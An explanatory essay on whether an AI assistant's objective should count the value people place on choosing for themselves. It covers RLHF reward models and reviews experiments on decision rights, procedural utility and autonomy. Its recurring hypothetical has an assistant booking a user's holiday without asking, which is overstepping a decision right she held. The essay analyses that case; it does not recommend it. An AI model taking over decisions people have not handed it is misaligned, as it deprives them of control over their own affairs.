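# Should an AI assistant's objective count the value people get from choosing for themselves?

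## What it means for choosing to have value of its own

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as drafting a letter or buying a ticket. Developers train it to increase a quantity called its *objective*, which is usually based at least partly on human judgements of how good the assistant's work is. People often care who makes a decision as well as how it turns out. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied that concern for decades, mostly in relation to governments, employers and courts. It now matters for software too, because assistants have begun to act as well as advise. Booking.com's new agent, Lola, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

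### A holiday she would have picked anyway

Suppose an assistant has read years of a traveller's messages and bookings, and can predict without error which holiday she would choose. It books her a week in Lisbon without asking. If she had spent three evenings comparing flights and hotels, she would have booked the same room for the same week. Has she lost anything by not choosing for herself?

Some people would count only the three evenings she has gained, but most seem to care about making the choice too. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports asking people about "predictive shopping", in which a seller works out what a customer will want and sends it before she orders. Most preferred to choose actively. A Booking.com survey of some 37,000 people suggests a similar preference. According to the Swedish news site Realtid, in *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* (2026),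 89 per cent want to use AI to plan future trips, but 12 per cent are comfortable with AI deciding on its own.

Surveys about real products are weak evidence on the Lisbon case, however, because real products make mistakes. Only 6 per cent of the same respondents trust the technology fully, and a person who expects the wrong dates or a bad hotel has good reason to keep the decision, whether or not she values choosing for itself. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 289 American adults how much of a task they would hand over if an AI could do all of it. On average, people wanted more automation for travel than for any other area, but they chose full automation in only 21.1 per cent of their answers about it. Trust was the main predictor in the statistical model, with each extra point of trust on a five-point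 scale associated with about half a point more automation. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with less automation, but the effect was about a sixth of the size. Wheeler and colleagues take this to suggest that taking part has an "experiential value" beyond the outcome. That may be right, but it covers the pleasure of doing a thing as well as the value of deciding it, and a traveller who enjoys guidebooks could keep reading them after the assistant had booked.

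Assuming a perfect predictor rules out mistakes, which separates two kinds of value that the surveys mix. The *instrumental value of choosing* is what a person gains because her choice leads to a result she likes better. Someone who orders her own dinner, for example, usually gets a dinner she likes. The *intrinsic value of choosing* is what she gains or loses by choosing when the result stays the same. It can be negative. A daughter who has to pick between two equally promising operations for her father may well prefer that the surgeon pick, even if she knows that the surgeon would make the same choice.

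A little notation makes the split exact. Write $V(x, d)$ for how good it is for the traveller that result $x$ comes about with $d$ as the one who decides. Let $p$ be the holiday she would pick and $a$ the one the assistant would pick. The difference between her deciding and the assistant deciding is then

$$V(p, \text{her}) - V(a, \text{assistant}) = [V(p, \text{her}) - V(a, \text{her})] + [V(a, \text{her}) - V(a, \text{assistant})].$$

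The first bracket is the instrumental value of choosing, since only the result changes, and the second is the intrinsic value, since only the decider changes. If the predictor is perfect, $p$ and $a$ are the same holiday and the first bracket is zero, so any complaint she still has must come from the second.

With an ordinary assistant, both the instrumental value of choosing and its value in itself count. Suppose a user would rate her own holiday plan at 70 out of 100 and the assistant's, which draws on better information, at 78. The instrumental value of choosing is then minus 8. The assistant does better by booking its plan if deciding for herself is worth 5 to her on the same scale, and by leaving the decision to her if it is worth 12. An assistant that considers only how she rates the holidays would book in both cases.

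### What a perfect prediction leaves out

A *decision right* is the authority to settle a particular matter, and whoever holds one can keep it or hand it over. If the traveller had told her assistant in January to book whatever it thought best, she would have used her decision right by giving it away or, in the words of Sunstein's title, by choosing not to choose. In the example she gave no such permission, and the assistant took over the decision.

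It is hard to say what the traveller lost when the assistant booked Lisbon for her. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) gives the most careful definitions. A person has freedom when their own preferences cause their result, and suffers interference when somebody else's preferences cause it. The paper does not define freedom by who performs the action, because someone who picks from a list of near-identical options acts without having any real freedom. In the Lisbon case, the assistant would have booked Norway if the traveller had preferred it. Her preferences caused the result and the assistant added none of its own, so by this definition she kept her freedom and suffered no interference.

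Yet Neri and Rommeswinkel also require, when they motivate the definition, that a person with different preferences could *select a different action* and so reach a different result. The traveller selected nothing. In most situations the two conditions come to the same thing, since a person's preferences usually affect what happens to her through what she does. A perfect predictor pulls them apart, and anyone who still thinks that she lost something must hold that her own act of deciding matters, over and above the influence of her tastes. (It takes very little to bring interference back. If the assistant leans even slightly towards hotels that pay its maker a commission, someone else's preferences have entered the result.)

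One could also doubt that she already had a preference for the assistant to read. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) raises this doubt about a bigger decision, which questions science should pursue. The paper assumes, for argument's sake, that an AI understands human values perfectly, but argues that values "are not fixed facts waiting to be discovered". Even if the AI chose correctly, its choice would bypass the deliberation by which a community decides what it cares about. This applies only partly to one traveller, because deliberation gives a community's decision authority over members who disagree, and a woman planning a week off has nobody to overrule. But perhaps her sister lives in Lisbon, and on the second evening of comparing hotels she would have noticed that this was why she kept coming back to it. Because the assistant predicted her choice, she gets the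 week with her sister but doesn't discover why she wanted to go there. It is arguable whether that loss is intrinsic, since knowing her own mind better would help her with later decisions, which is instrumental value.

### Wanting to choose, feeling in control, being better off

People arguing about choice can easily confuse three claims: that people want to choose, that choosing makes them feel in control, and that they are better off for having chosen. Any one can be true without the other two, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

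People show that they want to choose for themselves by how they behave, especially by what they will give up to keep a decision. Laboratory studies such as *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) have measured this. But people can want things that do them no good. Economists who follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman therefore distinguish *decision utility*, which they infer from what people choose, from *experienced utility*, which is how people's lives feel to them. For a driver who insists on his own route and arrives late and cross, choosing the route had high decision utility but low experienced utility.

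People can feel in control without having control. The assistant could show the traveller Lisbon beside two hotels that it knows she will reject. She would pick Lisbon and feel that she had chosen, although the assistant had settled the matter when it drew up the list. A person free to choose among four hundred hotels, on the other hand, can feel that she has lost control of the search. The feeling of control still has some value. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people rely on AI advisors, cites research in which restricting people's choices could make a task feel less autonomous and less meaningful even when their performance improved. That is evidence about how the work felt to them, but it doesn't show whether they were worse off in the long run.

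Whether people are better off for choosing is harder to establish than whether they feel in control or want to choose. People can benefit from a choice they never asked for, such as a teenager whose parents make him plan his own summer, and the benefit may take years to show. Mistakes about whether people are better off also do the most harm. A developer who tried to increase people's feeling of control could succeed by offering sham choices, and one who deferred to their wish to choose could leave them with decisions that make them miserable.

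### Procedural utility and the description of a result

The idea that choosing matters apart from its results is old. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that a just society should secure certain central capabilities for everyone, including practical reason, the ability to form a conception of a good life and plan one's own. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan consider autonomy, the experience of being the source of one's own actions, an innate psychological need, along with competence and relatedness.

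Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), three economists at the University of Zurich, built on Deci and Ryan to bring the idea into economics. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, they use *procedural utility* to mean the well-being that comes from how people reach a decision, apart from what the decision produces. By utility they mean pleasure, pain and satisfaction with life, and they do not simply infer it from choices. They trace procedural utility to people's sense of self, because people learn from a procedure whether others regard them as capable and think their views count. One of their examples, much like the traveller with her ticket to Lisbon, is a university lecturer who is unhappy that nobody consulted him about a decision he entirely agrees with.

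Their best evidence in that paper is a 1993 study by Lind and colleagues, in which people with real lawsuits went through arbitration, received an award, and could accept it or go to trial. The size of the award relative to the original claim affected whether they accepted, but whether they thought the procedure fair mattered much more. This is good evidence that people care about procedures, but it is limited as evidence about choosing for two reasons. First, Frey and colleagues have to infer the litigants' well-being from whether they accepted the award. Second, the litigants did not decide their own cases. They valued a fair hearing, which included having a say. Procedural utility is thus wider than the intrinsic value of choosing, and an assistant that asked the traveller what she thought and then booked as it saw fit might give her some procedural utility without giving her any right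 to decide.

An economist may object that a procedure people value is just another outcome and doesn't need its own name. Frey and colleagues accept that everything a person values can be called an outcome, but they write that in practice economists' models count instrumental results, often only money, and leave the procedure out. They draw a comparison with transaction costs, which were always costs like any other but became a useful concept for economists only after someone named them.

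Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) argues that a person's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including "the identity of the chooser". Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, which is the result alone, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host sat her in it, but she won't rush to take it herself and picks a worse one. Her behavior looks inconsistent if we record only which chair she gets, but it makes sense once we include who chose it. Choosing has negative intrinsic value in this example, since she gets more out of the good chair when someone else decides.

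Sen concludes that people can still maximise over comprehensive outcomes, although some of the regularities that standard models of rational choice assume then need significant modification. In the holiday example, the week that the traveller plans and the week that the assistant plans have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. Whether an assistant can distinguish the two weeks depends on which kind of outcome its training uses.

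### How an assistant gets its objective

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and then shape its behaviour. A common method relies on comparisons. People look at two responses to the same request and mark the better one. From many thousands of such marks the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each response a score. In the usual version they fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring response $A$ to response $B$ is

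$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and the further $A$ scores above $B$, the closer the probability comes to one. The developers then let the assistant produce responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, how far comparisons can go: with about 900 of them they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written down a score. Developers now add other signals, such as automatic tests of whether a piece of code runs, or AI judges in place of human ones.

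The objective here is the score that training increases. It can differ from what the developers wanted, because the reward model learns only from the comparisons. It can also differ from what the finished assistant pursues, because training shapes behaviour without writing a goal into the program.

Suppose the people making the comparisons see only two finished holidays, one that the traveller planned and one that the assistant booked unasked, and both are the same week in Lisbon. No number of such comparisons could teach a reward model to score them differently. At best, the model learns *outcome satisfaction*, which is how much a person likes the result regardless of who decided it. If the judges see the whole exchange, including whether the assistant asked the traveller first, they can see who chose, and the score will reflect this to the extent that they care about it. But they might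 equally reward the assistant for avoiding the bother of a question.

Whether an objective should count the value of choosing therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether choosing has value for people when the results are equal, and how much. Some philosophers deny that any such value is intrinsic. The second is whether an objective can represent that value, which differs from person to person and from one matter to the next, and is sometimes negative. The third is whether leaving it out harms people, by leading those with assistants trained on outcome satisfaction to decide less for themselves than is good for them. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. For example, the traveller might care a great deal about planning her own holidays, but an objective that left this out might still do her no harm if she only had to tell the assistant to ask first.

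## Measuring the value of choosing apart from its results

The intrinsic value of choosing is hard to measure because a person who insists on making a decision may expect to make it better than anyone else would. Bartling and colleagues mention a finding that people who work for themselves give up earnings to do so. These people could be paying for independence, but they could also have expected their businesses to do better than they did. Questionnaires have the same weakness as the surveys about travel.

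Outside thought experiments like the Lisbon one, nobody has a perfect predictor that would reduce the instrumental value of choosing to zero, so people's behaviour normally reveals only the sum of instrumental and intrinsic value. To isolate the intrinsic value, experimenters can work out what the better result is worth to each person and subtract it, or use options that the person likes equally well, so that choosing doesn't lead to a better result.

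### Subtracting the value of the result

Bartling and colleagues measured the value of choosing by subtraction. They paired participants in Zurich, mostly students, as a *principal*, who started with the right to decide, and an *agent*, to whom she could give it. Whoever ended up with the right picked one of two versions of a project and then an effort level, which was also the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Only the person who decided paid for the effort, in points that the experimenters later exchanged for money. In one of the ten games, a successful project earned the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed project earned her 100.

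The principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. The agent committed to an effort level without seeing her minimum. If his effort reached it, he made the decision. Otherwise she made it, with an effort level she had also fixed in advance.

The minimum is useful because the principal's best answer doesn't depend on what she expects the agent to do. Her best minimum is the effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over are equally attractive to her, everything considered. If she sets it higher, she may keep a decision she would rather have given away, and if she sets it lower, she may give away one she would rather have kept.

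In the game above, a principal who cares only about her average winnings should set her minimum for the agent's effort at 40. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 60, which costs her 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. If the agent decides, he will pick the version he prefers, and an effort of 40 gives her 100 points plus a 40 per cent chance of another 90, which also averages 136. If she sets her minimum at 60, she is demanding an average of 154 points to give up a decision worth 136 to her, and the extra 18 points look like the value she places on staying in charge.

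Real principals may also dislike risk or care about what the agent earns, so average winnings are not enough. Bartling and colleagues therefore added a second part, in which they turned each principal's decisions into pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair had the odds and payoffs she would face if she kept the decision, and the other had those she would face if the agent just met her minimum. They showed her all 20 lotteries in random order, without mentioning projects or agents or saying where the lotteries came from, and asked what sure payment she would accept in place of each. The payment rules gave her a financial incentive to answer honestly.

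If deciding had no value of its own, a principal would value both lotteries in a pair equally, because her own minimum had made them equally attractive. On average, the 69 principals valued the lotteries from handing over the decision 16.7 per cent more highly than the lotteries from keeping control, so they had been accepting less valuable lotteries in order to decide for themselves. The gap appeared in all ten games, and it was positive on average for 83 per cent of the principals and negative for 16 per cent.

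When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the gap in points roughly doubled too, so the value the principals placed on being in charge grew with the stakes. The gap was also larger when principal and agent had similar interests than when they had conflicting ones. Conflict raises the instrumental value of choosing, which may explain why people seem to cling to control most when they disagree with the other side, but the method has already taken that value out. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people get more satisfaction from a decision that also benefits someone else. If they are right, a person may be unwilling to hand over a decision even to a delegate who shares her aims completely.

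They also checked several other explanations. People might believe they are luckier when they act themselves, but 91 per cent of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs. Dislike of losses might explain the gap, but the principals who most disliked losses did not show larger gaps. A principal might also put in little effort herself to punish an agent who had fallen short of her minimum, which would make the lottery from keeping control look bad. The gap should then be largest where the minimum was low, because missing a low minimum is especially unhelpful, but it was larger where the minimum was high.

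This is strong evidence that the principals valued something besides the result. It is less clear what that was, because the right to decide gave them a say over the agent's earnings as well as their own. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The lotteries from handing over the decision were only 7.1 per cent better in average winnings.

### Making the results equal

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to Choose*, avoided the subtraction by finding two options that a person likes equally. Their participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A stayed the same, paying 1,600 points with a probability of 75 per cent and 600 otherwise. Lottery B paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal probability, and the computer adjusted the larger prize after each answer. If someone picked A when B's larger prize was 2,000 and B when it was 2,300, the prize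 that made her like both equally had to be between those amounts. The computer chose each new prize to give as much information as possible about that amount and about how consistently she was answering.

In the second part, each participant saw lottery A beside the version of B that she seemed to like equally well. She could choose between them herself or delegate the choice to an anonymous participant, who earned a fixed fee. She made this decision ten times at different prices, sometimes having to pay to choose and sometimes receiving a bonus for choosing. The researchers used her answers to estimate her *willingness to pay to choose*, the most she would give up to decide for herself. A negative figure means that she would pay to delegate.

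Someone who cares only about results should pay nothing either to choose or to avoid choosing, since neither lottery is better for her and even a careless or incompetent delegate can't harm her. Yet the 1,422 online participants were willing to pay an average of 67 points to choose, or 5 per cent of the expected value of lottery A. Participants differed widely. To choose for themselves, 53.8 per cent would give up some of the expected value, 14 per cent of it on average. Another 27.1 per cent would give up an average of 9 per cent to avoid choosing, and the other 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way. The median was only 12 points, so a minority who would pay much more raised the average.

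Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a university laboratory, and they ran another version online in which the delegate was a coin toss.

| Sample | Delegate | People | Average willingness to pay (points) | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online | Another person | 1,422 | 67 | 53.8% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Online, most consistent only | Another person | 696 | 76 | 54.7% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
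| Laboratory | Another person | 123 | 43 | 45.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |
| Online | Coin | 195 | 33 | 46.7% | 22.1% | 31.3% |

Everything rests on the two lotteries really being equal for the person who faces them. If the computer got her point of indifference slightly wrong, she would still have a reason to choose, namely to get the lottery she liked a little better. Three findings make this an unlikely explanation. First, the computer could locate the point very precisely for the half of the sample who answered most consistently, and for them the advantage still to be had from picking the better lottery was worth less than 1 per cent of the lottery's value. They were willing to pay slightly more than the full sample. Second, among the 743 participants who ended up making the choice themselves, 49.3 per cent took lottery A and 50.7 per cent took B, which is what one would expect if they had no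 favourite. Third, people who said that they trusted others were no readier to delegate. Leftover differences between the lotteries probably do inflate the figure for the 4 per cent of participants who answered almost at random, but not for the rest. (The researchers had already dropped 370 people for whom they could find no point of indifference at all.)

The 5 per cent here is well below the 16.7 per cent in Zurich. Freundt and colleagues attribute the difference to their cleaner method, which isolates one motive and leaves less room for error. That is plausible, but the two percentages measure different things. The Zurich figure that compares expected payoffs is 7.1 per cent, which is not far from 5.

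### Another person or a coin

Willingness to pay to choose measures how much more people value deciding for themselves than having someone else decide. The 67 points could come from enjoying the choice or from disliking the alternative, and the experiment with a person as delegate cannot separate the two. The coin helps separate them because it takes the decision away from the participant without giving it to anyone else.

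Average willingness to pay was 33 points when the delegate was a coin, about half as much as when it was a person. This was significantly above zero in the whole sample, but among the 97 people who answered most consistently, the average was 15 points and not significantly above zero. They may still have valued choosing. If their answers varied about as much as those of the whole coin sample, their true average could be anywhere from about minus 19 to 48 points. Even the top of that range is well below the 76 points that equally consistent people would pay to keep the decision from another person.

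Freundt and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a coin or a person, which weakens the comparison. They ran the coin version in August 2023, at least a year and a half after the two main online waves, and its participants differed in nationality from those in the earlier waves. Someone who hands a choice to a coin may also not have given up control, since she has arguably made a deliberate choice of a half-and-half mixture of the two lotteries, and nobody else has decided anything.

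This mixture raises another possible explanation, which is that some people like randomness when they choose between lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva found in 2017 that 29 per cent of their participants would pay to let a random device choose, close to the 27.1 per cent who paid to delegate to a person. A negative willingness to pay may therefore reflect a liking for randomness rather than a dislike of deciding, and a positive one may reflect a dislike of randomness. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which motive is at work. But a taste for or against randomness should matter about equally whether the delegate is a coin or a stranger, so it does not easily explain why people paid twice as much to keep the decision from a stranger as from a coin. Roughly half of the 67 points seems to be related to the delegate being a person. The other half could come from valuing one's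 own choice, from disliking randomness, or from both.

### Having influence or escaping someone else's

Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives directly. To freedom and interference they add *power*, which a person has when her preferences cause somebody else's result. To measure freedom they ask how much one could learn about her result from knowing what she prefers. In its simplest form the measure is

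$$F = \sum_{t}\sum_{o} P(o, t)\,\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid t)}{P(o)},$$

where $t$ stands for her possible preferences and $o$ for her possible results. If the result is just as likely whatever she prefers, $F$ is zero. If there are two equally likely results and her preference settles which one she gets, $F$ is one. Putting the other person's preferences in place of hers gives a measure of interference, and putting the other person's results in place of hers gives a measure of power.

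In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment with 244 students in Cologne, one player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card. In a typical round, one card was worth 75 points to the bidder and the other 25. If she won the right, she saw which card was better for her and took it. If she lost, the other player picked the card that was better for himself without knowing which one she wanted, so she had an even chance of getting 75 or 25. The right to pick was therefore worth 25 points to a bidder who didn't mind risk, and more to one who disliked it. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each bidder's attitude to risk with a separate set of lottery questions and used it to work out what she should have bid. On average, bids exceeded this amount by about 20 per cent of the difference between the high and low payoffs.

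They then changed what the winner got. In some rounds her pick also affected the other player's earnings, which gave her power, but bids were no higher in those rounds. In another version, the winner's box held a single card that always paid her the high amount. She had nothing to choose, so winning gave her no freedom. Beyond securing the payoff, it only kept the other player's preferences from affecting her result. People who wanted influence over their own results should have bid less in this version, but the excess in bids was about the same. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference.

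That conclusion is not very secure. Only 22 of the bidders in the analysis played the single-card version. In the round with payoffs of 75 and 25, the bidders whom the interference model fitted best overbid by about 19 points. The estimated difference between versions was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so a taste for freedom could account for nearly half of the excess. The benchmark is also a problem, because every version of the card game involved interference and the lottery questions did not. Anything else that makes people bid high in an auction could therefore be mistaken for a dislike of interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel acknowledge this, and reply that other researchers have found a similar reluctance to give up decisions in games without an auction.

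The coin results also support them. A coin has no preferences, so by their definition it cannot interfere with anyone. People who cared only about avoiding interference would pay nothing to keep a coin from deciding for them. The most consistent participants came close to paying nothing, although the sample as a whole did not. Across the two experiments, the best-supported motive is a dislike of other people having a say. Valuing one's own say appears to play a smaller and less certain part.

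Power may matter more than the card game suggests. The bidder never learned what the other player wanted, so she could not knowingly help or thwart him, which may have made power over him less appealing. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) used a method designed to exclude any benefit from the results, and found that people in six countries value influence over others for its own sake. Part of the 16.7 per cent in Zurich may therefore reflect the value of power over the agent. Power over others cannot explain the 5 per cent in the later study, because the participant's choice there did not affect anyone else's earnings.

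### Betting on oneself

People also pay for control when no one else is making a decision for them. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants also estimated separately how likely each answer was to be right. Based on these estimates, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

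In the 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20 per cent more likely to bet on themselves than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money. Overconfidence explained some of this gap, and only 34 per cent of it could be attributed solely to a wish for control. An observer who saw the bets but did not ask about beliefs could have overstated that wish about threefold.

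But betting on oneself is not quite the same as deciding for oneself. The partner was not choosing anything for the participant and didn't know that anyone had bet on the answer. A participant who bet on herself might have disliked depending on a partner, or she might equally have enjoyed winning through her own knowledge. The experiment extends the evidence beyond lotteries, but it doesn't show which of these motives people were paying to satisfy.

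### Differences between people and countries

It is hard to predict who will pay to choose. Freundt and colleagues gave their first group of participants standard psychological questionnaires on how far they feel in control of their lives, how capable they feel and how much they want control. None of the scores was significantly related to willingness to pay. Men were willing to pay more than women on average, and so were people who described themselves as willing to take risks, but other personal characteristics explained little. Asking people how much they like being in control is therefore a poor way to predict what they would give up for it, at least when the choice is between lotteries.

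Country seems to matter more. Freundt and Herz (2025), in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured willingness to pay in large general-population samples in nine countries. The preference for choosing was widespread, but its strength varied greatly between countries. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity, but the differences between countries did not follow measures of individualism. They seemed instead to correlate with *power distance*, a measure of how people see and accept hierarchy. The differences also predicted how much firms in a country let lower-level managers decide. With only nine countries, these cross-country patterns are merely suggestive.

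*Freedom counts* (2025) points to more agreement. Its 4,902 participants in ten countries compared sets of options for other people, in a setting relevant to public policy. An overwhelming majority attached intrinsic value to freedom, and the results were "strikingly robust across countries". The two findings are compatible, because people who judge options for others give up nothing themselves. Most of the participants also ranked freedom by the number of options, which is separate from who picks among them. People in many countries may agree that freedom is good but disagree about how much they would give up to make a particular decision themselves.

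### Small sums and strange choices

The sums in these experiments are small. In the online study by Freundt and colleagues, 67 points were worth less than seven pence, which a participant might pay on a whim. In the laboratory, the same number of points was worth several times as much. Average willingness to pay there was 43 points, or about 22 Swiss centimes, which was not significantly different from the online figure, although the median fell to zero. The Zurich experiment gives better evidence on stakes because the same people faced both payoff levels. They gave up about twice as much when the payoffs doubled, so small stakes don't explain why the effect exists. But Zurich participants earned about 75 francs for the whole session, so we can't safely infer that someone would pay 50 euros to choose her own 1,000-euro holiday.

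Lotteries are also an odd thing to choose between. Freundt and colleagues used them because researchers can adjust a prize in tiny steps until a person likes two options equally, but they warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on context. People express almost nothing about themselves by choosing between two gambles, and may express a good deal by choosing a holiday, career or home, so the lotteries could understate what people would pay to choose. The lotteries could also overstate it, because picking one takes a few seconds and has no consequences for anyone else. People might pay much more to be rid of a decision like the daughter's choice between two operations for her father.

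The method would also work for more ordinary choices. A researcher could adjust one hotel's nightly rate until a traveller liked it as much as another hotel, then ask how large a discount the traveller would want in return for letting someone else pick between them.

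## Whether having a choice makes people better off

The people who gave up money to pick their own lottery may have been no happier for having picked it. To find out whether choosing benefits people, researchers have to measure their mood, motivation or health. Much of this research tests *self-determination theory*, which grew out of Deci and Ryan's work on motivation in the 1970s.

### Autonomy as a need

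The theory calls autonomy a need, which is a stronger claim than saying that people like it. People do badly without something they need, whatever their age or culture and whether or not they value it, much as someone can suffer from lacking a vitamin she has never heard of. The claim that autonomy is a need would be false if the members of some culture constantly felt controlled and still flourished.

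In the theory, autonomy means acting willingly and not under pressure, which is different from choosing. A patient who takes the drug her doctor recommends because she trusts the doctor and wants to get well acts autonomously, although she didn't pick the drug. A student who chooses law to escape his father's contempt acts with little autonomy, although he made a choice. Offering a choice can support someone's autonomy, but so can explaining the reason for a rule or acknowledging that a task is dull.

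*Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022), a review of consumer research, also separates autonomy from *personal control*, the feeling that one's choice will produce the result one wants. A game-show contestant who freely picks one of three closed doors has autonomy but hardly any control over whether she wins a car or a goat.

These distinctions limit what we can conclude from the theory about delegation. Someone who gladly lets a travel agent plan her week may be acting with complete autonomy, so even conclusive evidence that people need autonomy would not show that she should plan the week herself.

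### What the correlations show

Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, reviewed 60 meta-analyses of research on the theory. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, here usually a correlation. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things have no straight-line relationship. The average correlation in psychological research is about 0.2. The table gives several correlations from the review, and one for care-home residents from *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences*.

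| People | Studies or samples | Compared with autonomy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| East Asian and Western countries | 36 | Subjective well-being | 0.46 |
| Students and employees | 16 | Positive emotion | 0.39 |
| Students and employees | 11 | Negative emotion | −0.30 |
| Older people | 17 | Depression | −0.27 |
| Residents of care homes | 18 | Well-being | 0.33 |

The first row comes from Yu and colleagues (2018), who combined samples totalling almost 13,000 people. They found no difference between East Asian and Western countries, although critics had argued that autonomy matters much less in East Asia. In *Self‐Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, Hagger and McAnally Star (2026) note that earlier studies had consistently linked the theory's needs and motives to outcomes such as job satisfaction, though the size of the links varied substantially between studies.

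Researchers have replicated the correlation between autonomy and well-being many times, but it is hard to interpret. Cheerful people may describe the same job as freer than gloomy people do. Frailty may leave a care home resident with both fewer decisions to make and lower spirits. And people often rate their autonomy and well-being on similar questionnaires, so a habit of choosing high numbers would raise both scores.

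Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by adjusting for how well people were doing at the start. In *Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being*, a study of students with disabilities, support for autonomy from people close to them still predicted their well-being after this adjustment. But this support explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in well-being, and students with supportive friends and families probably have other advantages too.

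People who feel autonomous also tend to feel competent and close to others, which makes it difficult to measure how much autonomy itself contributes to well-being. *Paths to Autonomous Motivation and Well-being*, a study of students in the health professions, included all three needs in one statistical model. Competence and relatedness (feeling close to others) had significant links to well-being, but autonomy did not. This is only weak evidence against a link between autonomy and well-being, because the estimate for autonomy (0.26) was nearly as large as the one for competence (0.29) but much less precise. The model also included autonomous motivation, which overlapped so heavily with autonomy that it was hard to separate the two.

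Botti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 63 nations in which freedom of choice explained well-being better than wealth did, but greater freedom was also associated with more depression and stress.

Meta-analyses also depend on their authors' decisions. In the 1990s, two groups combined largely the same experiments to see whether rewards reduce people's motivation. Self-determination theory predicts that controlling rewards do. One group called the effect a myth. The other, led by Deci, reported that the first had left out results and copied some numbers wrongly, and found the effect after correcting these errors. Ryan and colleagues cite this dispute as a warning about meta-analysis, but they are hardly neutral, since Ryan is one of the theory's founders.

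### Working for oneself

If Frey and colleagues are right that people get well-being from procedures as well as results, then self-employed people should be happier in their jobs than employees who earn the same. Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey reported this in two 2008 papers. In *Being Independent Is a Great Thing*, self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees, even after Benz and Frey allowed for income and hours. In *The Value of Doing What You Like*, they found the same difference across 23 countries and traced it mainly to more interesting work and greater autonomy.

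The pattern is thus common, and it fits the finding that people give up earnings to work for themselves. But it has two weaknesses as evidence of procedural utility. First, interesting work is something a job provides, like pay, so only the part of the difference due to autonomy counts. A baker who runs her own shop could hardly say how much of her contentment comes from deciding what to bake and how much from baking. Second, people choose whether to be self-employed. Those who enjoy independence are more likely to try it, and those whose businesses fail often go back to working for someone else, which leaves the more contented owners in the comparison.

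### The nursing-home plants

An experiment avoids this problem if the researchers decide who gets a choice. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, describes the most famous one. At a nursing home in Connecticut, the administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. On the fourth floor, the administrator stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves, and the residents got choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants.

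According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness on the fourth floor rose from 6.31 a week before the meeting to 6.65 three weeks after it. On the second floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but the figures cover only 45 people, about half of those in the experiment. Langer and Rodin also reported that the fourth-floor residents became more alert and more active in the life of the home.

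Eighteen months later they went back and found that fewer of the residents who had looked after their own plants had died. This finding made the experiment famous, but it rested on a miscalculation. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall quotes a correction from the following year that reduced the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73. If the treatment had no effect, chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero as 3.14 in about 2 in 1,000 studies, and at least as far as 1.73 in about 80 in 1,000. The correction calls the result "only marginally significant", but few people seem to have read it. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*, in the trade publication McKnight's, reports a count by the psychologist James Coyne in which scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times. Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true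 effect on mortality, because a study this small could easily miss one.

The study's design is a worse problem than its arithmetic. Langer and Rodin assigned each treatment to one whole floor, so a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor could have produced the same results. Having more residents on each floor would not have helped. The treatment also combined a speech, some choices and a plant to care for, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

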